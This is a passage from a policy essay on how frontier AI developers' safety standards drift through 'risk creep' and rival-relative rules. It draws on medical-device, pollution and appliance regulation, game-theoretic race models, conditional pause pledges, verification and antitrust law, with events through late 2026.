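The other kind of decline can happen even if no company is careless. Suppose ten developers each release one update a month, and each update raises the yearly chance of some catastrophe by 1% of its current value. If the chance starts at 1%, the first update raises it to 1.01%, a difference that no test could detect. After a year and 120 updates, the chance has grown by a factor of 1.01¹²⁰, or about 3.3, to 3.3%. After two years it is almost 11%.

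The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It warns that models that each add too little risk to cross a threshold may together add a great deal. It also warns of the more sudden decline, in which irresponsible developers shift the baseline for everyone.

The risk compounds because each developer compares its update with the world as it is that month. If all ten instead used January's risk as a fixed baseline, and each could add at most 1% of it over the year, total risk would rise by at most 10%. If each also had to count the other nine's additions toward its 1% limit, the whole industry could add only 1%.

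Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. The Forum points out that a company with a fixed baseline could fall behind rivals that have none, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals can already get the same help from ordinary software, a 2023 baseline would exaggerate what a new model adds.

With a moving baseline, a company can also get a large increase in risk approved by splitting it across releases. A rule that allows each release to raise the risk by up to 2% would block a single release that raised it by 12%, but it would allow twelve monthly releases that each raised it by 1%, for a total increase of 12.7%. This could happen unintentionally. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it needed faster tests to keep up.

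The example leaves out everything that lowers risk, such as better filters and better defences against disease. If these cut the danger by 10% a month, they would slightly more than cancel the ten updates. So small increases accumulate only if protection improves more slowly than the models become dangerous. A developer that looks only at its own marginal risk would not notice whether this was happening.

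### Three rules for the same three developers

A relative standard can also rise. Suppose an independent tester scores each developer's safeguards out of 100, giving Alder 100, Birch 90 and Cedar 60. Alder and Birch would like to save money, and Cedar does as little as its rule allows. The table compares three rules that they might all follow, and shows what would happen if Cedar later ignored the rule and fell to 30.

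| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Average | After Cedar falls to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 100 | 90 | 60 | 83.3 | |
| Match the weakest rival | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Stay 10% above the weakest rival | 66 | 66 | 60 | 64 | 33, 33, 30 |
| Match the strongest rival | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100, 100, 30 |

The first two rules only let a company lower its safeguards, so Cedar does not have to improve under either. The third requires the weaker companies to catch up.

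The middle rule resembles OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than a careless rival's, although OpenAI gives no percentage. OpenAI says in its framework that the promise is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and the rule does prevent some races. If Alder and Birch were the only developers, Alder could drop no further than 99, which is 10% above Birch, and Birch could not drop at all. But with Cedar in the market, both end up 6 points above Cedar and fall when it falls. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk might stop the decline earlier.

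Under the first rule, the decline stops at Cedar's level. It would not stop if each developer were allowed to be slightly weaker than its weakest rival, on the grounds that a small addition to the risk does not matter. If the three developers took turns setting their safeguards 2% below the current lowest score, that score would fall from 60 to about 47 in twelve turns.

The third rule also has a weakness, because Alder has nobody to match. If Alder fell to 92 before the others caught up, they would only have to reach 92.

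All three rules are relative standards, and whether safeguards get better or worse depends on which rival the rule selects. A rule's wording can leave that choice unclear. The Frontier Model Forum mentions an approach in which developers commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline". If the baseline is the average, Cedar has to rise to 83. If it is the lowest standard of any company on the market, Alder may drop to 60.

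### Medical devices

The United States has used a relative standard for medical devices since 1976. Most devices that need clearance go through a process called 510(k), in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, and so on back to products that were on sale in 1976, most of which nobody had systematically tested for safety.

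In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical trial in patients. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the hip's predicates, the earlier products its clearance relied on, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. They included older metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had already stopped using. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. Around 13% of people with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years, while the British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% within ten years.

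The chain can lead to a bad device even if no one knowingly approves one. Suppose that 3% of an original hip design fail within five years, and each new generation fails 5% more often than the last. After ten generations the rate is 4.9%. Detecting a single step, from 3% to 3.15%, would take a trial with more than 200,000 patients in each group. All ten comparisons could therefore find no difference, although comparing the tenth generation with the original would easily reveal one.

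The evidence on the whole system is less damning than the case of one hip implant. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that, of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that could cause serious harm or death, 71% involved devices that had come through 510(k) and 19% involved devices that had come through the FDA's stricter process, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. But 510(k) covers far more devices, so these shares do not show which process is more likely to let through a dangerous one.

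*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) offers better evidence that problems pass down the chain. It found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves as similar devices whose predicates had not. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, which may account for part of the difference.

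In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended replacing the process because it did not establish whether devices were safe and effective, though it did not claim that those on the market were generally unsafe. Similarly, a developer that has shown only that its model resembles a rival's has not established whether the model is safe.

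### Pollution limits and household appliances

Congress used a different comparison for toxic air pollution. Until 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to base its limits on the health risk from each pollutant, and it regulated only seven pollutants in twenty years. Congress then told it to base limits on what the best plants were already achieving. For most industries, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. New plants must do as well as the best similar plant.

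If an industry has 100 plants and the cleanest 12 emit an average of 2 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, all 100 must meet a limit of 2 grams, normally within three years. If one of the other 88 plants doubled its pollution, the limit would not change, because only the cleanest 12 determine it.

The EPA applied this method to coal-fired power stations in a 2012 rule. It later estimated that their mercury emissions were 86% lower in 2017 than in 2010. The rule was not the only cause, because cheap natural gas was also leading coal plants to close.

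Relative limits like these do not keep getting stricter forever. The law requires the EPA to review each one every eight years, but does not require it to recalculate the best 12%. Congress adopted the comparison because the health risk was hard to calculate, but it also required the agency to check whether the remaining pollution is still too dangerous and, if so, to tighten the limit.

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, does something similar for the energy efficiency of cars and household appliances. The government sets a target several years ahead for each product category, based on the most efficient product in it and expected technical progress. A manufacturer's sales in that category must meet the target on average, so it can still sell some less efficient models. According to the economy ministry, the efficiency of refrigerators improved by 55.2% between 1998 and 2004,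 compared with an expected 30.5%, and that of room air conditioners improved by 67.8% between 1997 and 2004, compared with an expected 66.1%.

The refrigerator figure may mean that the programme worked very well or that the target was too easy. Manufacturers advise on the targets and have reason to understate what they can achieve. Still, a company could not make the target easier by selling an unusually wasteful refrigerator.

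These programmes show that a relative standard can raise performance across an industry if its baseline is the best performers. But they had two advantages that comparisons between AI companies lack. A government chose the baseline and could punish companies that missed it, and it could measure the result directly, in grams of mercury or units of electricity. Nobody can measure protection against model theft or a bioweapon attack so easily.

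### What has happened among AI companies

Comparisons with rivals spread quickly after Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published similar wording in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had contained no such wording. These five companies and Anthropic were the six members the Frontier Model Forum listed in 2025, so the practice was most common among the largest and best-organised developers.

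Google DeepMind retreated a little in September 2025, when it removed a line saying that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But it also changed when it might lower the security around a model. In the February version, the comparison was with widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In the September version, it was with publicly available models that had weaker security, so Google DeepMind no longer needed some reason to think that the other models were harmless.

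#### Standards that fell

Anthropic's February 2026 change is the clearest case of a company lowering a standard because of its competitors. The company gave up a promise about future models but kept its existing safeguards, as one would expect if it is easier to not build a protection than to remove one.

OpenAI has also weakened some of its commitments, but without citing its rivals as a reason. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer test new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and planned to address this through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are existing models given additional training. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI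 had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that the company had been eroding its promises "little by little". Competition may well explain some of these changes. It gives a company reason to test faster even if rivals have excellent safeguards, whether or not the company's policy has a competitor clause. These cases are therefore evidence that competition can weaken safety, but only weak evidence that relative standards do.

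#### What rivals did after Anthropic's change

As of December 2026, no rival appears to have cited Anthropic's new policy as a reason for promising less. Williams and Freund had feared that some would, but had also hoped that rivals would copy its Risk Reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks by July, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The institute still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

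The legal deadlines make it hard to say how much Anthropic's example mattered. California's SB-53, for instance, requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, so a rival might publish something like a Risk Report even if Anthropic's had not influenced it.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in the same year. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and the early findings about Astra as reasons, both of which concerned OpenAI's own models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring when staff use a model.

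On 1 December OpenAI said that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Its *People must remain in control of the future* gives the September pause as an example and says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So OpenAI added protection without knowing what its rivals were doing, although it clearly disliked being in that position and used it to argue for shared standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based on TechCrunch reporting, Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

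The leading companies could also have justified weaker safeguards by pointing to the many unguarded open-weight models that are free to download. Instead, they kept their filters, and OpenAI added more, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in standards.

This evidence is weaker on gradual decline. Developers don't have to announce small increases in risk, and OpenAI's advisory group can take competitors into account in an ordinary review without telling anyone. Safeguards can also stay the same while the danger grows. Suppose Alder's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests both this year and next, but a request that gets through gives a beginner a 5% chance of making a weapon this year and a 25% chance next year. The filters' score is the same, but the risk from the requests that get through is five times as high. Keeping existing safeguards, as Anthropic did, is reassuring only if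 later models are not much more dangerous.

#### Standards that rose

Anthropic says that its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within a few months. OpenAI published its first framework before the end of 2023, but Google DeepMind did not publish one until May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. More than a dozen companies eventually published frameworks, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they did so after signing the Seoul Commitments, promises that companies made to governments in 2024. Governments therefore helped these policies spread.

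In these cases, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, rivals copied a public commitment. There is much less evidence that a company has strengthened a technical safeguard because a competitor's was better, as Anthropic promises to do in its newer clause. Outsiders would have trouble seeing such a change.

### Whether achievable goals raise standards more

Holden Karnofsky does not accept that Anthropic's new policy lowered the standard in any way that matters, because he doubts that any developer would have slowed down much to keep the old kind of promise. In his view, a company that cared little about safety would have made the promise to look good and abandoned it when it became hard to keep, while a company that did care would have spent its time worrying about requirements it could not meet. Either way, he thinks, the promise would have provided little protection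 when people needed it.

He prefers "ambitious but achievable" goals, which a company publishes and must explain any failure to meet. He compares this to running five kilometres, where aiming for a personal record works better than aiming for a world record.

His best evidence is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. To protect its models against people seeking chemical or biological weapons, the company had to build filters into its products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure partners selling Claude used the same filters. These tasks belonged to many teams with other priorities, and he credits the public goal with getting them to cooperate. Publishing a report on the filters also helped. When someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next report.

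He also gives a less successful example. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its network. He thinks this was reasonable but worries that it took attention away from ordinary security improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. A demanding standard can therefore improve the protections it covers while others are neglected.

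Karnofsky expects safety practices to spread by example. Some employees persuade their company to adopt a useful measure, and competitors who see the result feel pressure to match it. Governments can then require the measure more easily, because at least one company has shown that it can be done without falling behind. If he is right, a modest safeguard already in use may raise the industry's standard more than an excellent one that exists only in a policy.

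The jailbreak filters are imperfect evidence for the new approach, though, because Anthropic built them under the old one, when missing the standard could in principle have forced it to delay a model. Karnofsky thinks this threat mattered less than everyone in the company knowing the goal and knowing that its leaders supported it. He may be right, since he watched it happen, but he admits it is an open question whether the new goals will be as powerful without the threat.

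What a company can achieve also depends on how much time it has, and competition affects that. Suppose Alder could build filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests in twelve months, 95% in six or 85% in three. If its rivals release a new model every year, 99% is an ambitious but achievable goal. If they start releasing one every three months and Alder feels it must keep up, 85% becomes the ambitious but achievable goal. Alder could then lower its goal without mentioning a rival's safeguards, and nobody could accuse it of breaking a promise.

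Anthropic says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them. It publishes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, so outsiders can compare each version with the last and see whether the goals have become easier as the race has sped up.

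## The option of holding back together

A developer that compares itself with its rivals treats their conduct as fixed. That is reasonable for a single decision, since Alder cannot make Birch's choices. But Birch reasons about Alder in the same way. Both can therefore correctly conclude that racing is the safer choice given what the other is doing, while the world faces far more danger than if neither had raced.

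### A race between two labs

Suppose that Alder and Birch are the only developers near the frontier, and that the total risk of catastrophe is 30% if both race (all figures here are invented). If only one holds back, the risk is 33%, because the other carries on and the industry loses a careful competitor's research and example. If both hold back and use the time for safety work, the risk is 5%.

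| | Birch races | Birch holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder races** | 30% | 33% |
| **Alder holds back** | 33% | 5% |

If Birch is going to race, Alder lowers the risk from 33% to 30% by racing too, and the same is true for Birch if Alder is going to race. Each can truthfully claim to have lowered the risk by 3 percentage points, but the risk is still 25 points higher than if both had held back.

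If Birch is going to hold back, Alder should do the same, because racing would raise the risk from 5% to 33%. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both labs racing and both holding back, where neither lab would want to change its choice alone.

The outcome depends on what the labs expect of each other. Let *q* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch holding back. The risk is then 30 + 3*q* if Alder races and 33 − 28*q* if it holds back, so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 3/31, or about 10%. A lab that cared only about total risk should therefore hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race, because holding back adds only 3 points of risk if the rival races and lowers the risk by 28 points if the rival also holds back.

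Real developers also want to lead the field. Suppose each lab values leading as much as cutting total risk by *v* points. The labs are equally likely to lead if they make the same choice, and a lab that races alone always leads. Alder should then hold back only if *q* is above (3 + *v*/2)/31.

| Value of leading, in points of risk | Confidence in its rival that a lab needs before it holds back |
|---|---|
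| 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 40 | 74% |
| 56 | 100% |

Above 56 points, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet each would prefer that both hold back rather than both race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each choose what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had co-operated.

A lab would have to want victory very badly to accept 56 extra points of risk. The threshold is lower if the lab thinks AI is less dangerous or considers itself very careful. If it believes every figure in the first table should be a tenth as large, the threshold drops to 5.6 points. If Alder believes the risk would be only 15% if it raced alone, it will race against a restrained Birch as soon as leading is worth more than 20 points. A lab can therefore end up in a prisoner's dilemma because its founders sincerely believe the world is safer with them in the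 lead.

Donald Regan, an American philosopher and legal scholar, showed in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that people can fail in this way without wanting to win. In his example, Whiff and Poof each have a button. If both push, they produce 10 units of good. If neither does, they produce 6, and if only one pushes, they produce nothing. Suppose neither pushes. Each has done the best he could given the other's choice, because pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. Both have followed the rule of doing whatever has the best consequences, yet they have produced 4 fewer units than if both had pushed.

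Two labs that each race because the other is racing are in the same position as Whiff and Poof. Anyone who judges each lab separately, given what the other does, will find no fault with either.

Regan's solution was that each person should first find out who else is willing to co-operate, then play their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. Under this rule, Alder has to find out whether Birch would hold back too, rather than assume that it will race. If Birch would race regardless, the rule does not require Alder to stop. Whether Alder might still have a duty to hold back is a separate moral question.

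### How rivalry, numbers and information affect a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

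A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what happens when no team can do better by changing its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know. In their formulas, a safety level above 1 means full safety.

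- If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins with *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second strongest.

The last formula follows from the second team's incentives. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to reduce its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *es* is greater than Δ, so the leader can keep its safety as high as Δ/*e* without being overtaken. This limit rises with the leader's lead and falls with enmity.

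The first formula shows how much the teams lose by racing. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen full safety, each would still have won half the time and there would have been no disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the formulas when *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
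|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely here, and more teams usually do too. But if enmity is just 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 39% with two teams and 37.5% with three, because the best of three teams is usually stronger than the best of two and can take more precautions.

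Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that does not know where it stands has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is behind. The finding is clearest when informed teams are compared with teams that know nothing. Once each team knows its own capability, telling it the others' capabilities can reduce the danger, as it does in the table when enmity is 0.5.

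This does not necessarily count against testing rivals' models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Teams in the race model choose only once, and they cannot make agreements, watch each other's safety work or respond to it. In practice, information that helps a team decide how much risk to take could also help it check that a rival is keeping a promise.

In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race of many rounds, in each of which a company can work safely or take a risk to go faster. One strategy they studied is to start safely and then copy the rival's previous choice. The outcome depended heavily on how near the finish was. If a company can dominate the field soon, those that ignore safety win at society's expense, and there is a case for regulation. If the finish is far away, they found conditions in which society would benefit from more risk-taking, so rules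 that always demand safety could do harm.

This second result applies only to harms that stay within the company. In the newer model, a company whose gamble fails loses its own gains, whereas a disaster in the older model hurts everyone. The first result carries over to AI catastrophes. Copying a rival works only if enough rounds remain for the rival to care about the response, and a company that expects to win within a year may not care.

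### Karnofsky's reply

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described America's AI companies in July as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Holden Karnofsky had rejected that description in February. He said he did not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity.

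In both games described above, each lab would rather everyone held back than everyone raced. Karnofsky doubts this is true of every real company. A company that is behind may lose its chance to catch up if everyone stops, and it may also think the danger is small.

Suppose Birch is well behind Alder. Birch has a 30% chance of taking the lead if both race and a 10% chance if both hold back. It values leading as much as avoiding 20 percentage points of risk, and it estimates the total risk at 3% if both race and 0.5% if both hold back. To Birch, racing is worth 6 − 3, or 3 points, and holding back is worth 2 − 0.5, or 1.5 points. Birch therefore prefers that both race, and no promise from Alder, however trustworthy, would change that.

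But if Birch accepted Alder's estimates of 30% and 5%, racing would be worth 6 − 30, or −24, and holding back 2 − 5, or −3. Birch would then want an agreement. The companies in this example disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, so better evidence about the danger could make an agreement possible.

Karnofsky's "grey zone", in which the evidence shows neither a low risk nor a high one, is most harmful to attempts to hold back together. Nobody has shown the models to be safe or dangerous, so a careful company can argue for stopping and a rival for continuing without either being dishonest. An agreement to stop when a model is shown to be dangerous would not take effect. An agreement to stop until models are shown to be safe might last for years, and a company that doubts the danger would not sign it.

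Karnofsky says that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like a real alternative. He objects to promising in advance to pause whether or not other companies would slow down too. This is a strong argument against a unilateral promise, but it does not show that companies could not hold back together. Governments can force a reluctant company to comply, and the leading companies can slow down for a while without its cooperation.

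The leaders' joint lead also gives them more time than any of them has alone. Suppose that Alder is one month ahead of Birch, and both are eight months ahead of everyone else. Alder can stop for only a month before Birch passes it, but if both stop, they have eight months. The real gaps may be similar. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An agreement among the American companies could therefore give them most of a year instead of a few months.

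### "We stop if you stop"

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if others do it too. It lets a lab offer to hold back without the risk of being the only one to do so. Anthropic included one in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's policy also has clauses that depend on competitors being careful.

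OpenAI made an older promise of this kind in its Charter. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This would end the race by merging the competitors, so nobody would have to check that anyone had stopped. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough.

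Conditional promises have a logical weakness. Suppose that Alder and Birch each promise to hold back if the other does. They keep their promises if both hold back, but also if both race, because then neither condition is met. The promises make it possible for both to hold back, but Alder or Birch still has to do so first.

The labs could all stop on an agreed date, or on one set by a government. A lab could also stop first for a short time and continue the pause only if others followed. If Alder stops for two weeks and Birch ignores it, Alder has lost two weeks. If Birch stops too, they can both pause for another two weeks, and so on. This is the copying strategy from Han and colleagues' model, with a short first pause to limit the loss if others don't follow.

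The promise must also specify how many others have to join. Suppose Alder is one of five labs, and each of the others has an independent 90% chance of being willing to stop. If Alder requires all four to join, the chance that it will stop is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If it requires only three, the chance is about 95%, but one lab could then keep racing, and it would probably be the least careful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcements, called the June pledge one "that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. This criticism is fair if the pledge requires every lab to join, but Anthropic did not say whether a single refusal would release it.

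OpenAI took a different view that June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported its position that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules and safeguards. A law solves the problem of who starts because it binds everyone on the same day, including companies that prefer the race, such as the trailing Birch. It also leaves the decision to politicians, who may not want to make it.

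### Checking that a rival has stopped

Anthropic said a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic worried that a bad actor might use the pause to get ahead in secret.

The two-lab example suggests that the need for checking depends on why the labs are racing. A lab that cares only about total risk needs just 10% confidence that its rival won't cheat, so it could accept rather poor evidence. If the rival does cheat, the risk is 3 points higher than if both had raced. A lab that values leading at 40 points needs 74% confidence and would require much more thorough inspections. Demanding near-perfect verification before slowing down is easier to justify by a fear of losing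 than by a concern for total risk, unless a cheating rival would be far more dangerous than an ordinary competitor.

Amodei wants to place evaluators inside AI companies. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Unlike an outsider, an evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a large training run had started.

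Anthropic's own delay later in the year showed why this matters. The company announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The commentator still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company also mentioned the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

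Evaluators have to be independent to be useful. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A company that chooses and pays its own inspector may not convince its rivals, even if the inspector is honest.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, which makes agreements between competitors risky. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, an approach called the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and that a joint pause looks like one because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

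Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. An engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents catastrophes, since most of the victims would be people who had never bought anything from the companies. He doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out, when losing could mean paying triple damages.

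The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing obliges a company to take part. A formal contract would bind the companies, but it would also be the best evidence against them in court. Felstead thinks it would be more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, although one company's failed test would still limit another's output. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, checking and penalties, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

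Four consumers filed a class action in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written in an essay that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the answers as acceptance, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

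American officials are less worried than the companies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", or protecting the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thinks current law leaves enough room for co-operation on safety and has invited the labs to bring him their concerns. In 2014 the two agencies issued a statement reassuring companies that wanted to share technical information about cyberattacks, and they could do something similar for AI. But that statement did not cover agreements about how fast to develop products or when to release them, which a slowdown requires.

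Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the same division, says that AI companies don't need to co-ordinate to deliver safe products. This is true of an individual product, but in the two-lab example neither lab can end the race alone, however safe it makes its own model.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown, because it would also protect the companies that are ahead. In 2021, European regulators fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million over an agreement, which also included Daimler, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) mentions the case as a precedent for AI. Unlike the carmakers, who agreed to do less for public health than they could, companies that agreed to a safety pause would be committing to do more to protect the public. But a court would have to distinguish between these kinds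 of agreement, and a company that wanted to protect its lead would also call its agreement a safety measure.

If Congress required all developers to stop at the same threshold, they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What the companies did in 2026

#### Calls for restraint

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose language Fortune (2026) describes as careful and slightly vague. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Anthropic's June promise depended on such tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz emphasises that the signatories wanted mechanisms for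 future co-ordination, not an immediate slowdown.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His second step, after the evaluators, was for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

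Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Loupia notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg responded without endorsing the call. Still, the speed and breadth of the agreement are evidence against Karnofsky's view that this is not a coordination problem. Several direct competitors said publicly that they would prefer a slower race, and companies that simply saw a rival's restraint as an opportunity would have had little reason to say so.

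They gave up little by saying so, however. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to acting on it. The article also reports that OpenAI had decided not to go public that year while it continued its safety work, a bigger sacrifice than an endorsement.

#### Pauses, and what rivals did meanwhile

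Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's eleven-day pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it was delaying its next model, so some of Google's releases came during the delay.

Anthropic had almost certainly built Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped, because companies train and test models for months before releasing them. So these dates don't show that one lab raced while the other held back, even though they look like that outcome in the two-lab example. A company that wanted to exploit a rival's pause would start a larger training run or hire more people, and outsiders might not notice until it released the resulting model.

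Anthropic also continued some of its work, releasing two more models on 9 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 others. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, but exempts safety research.

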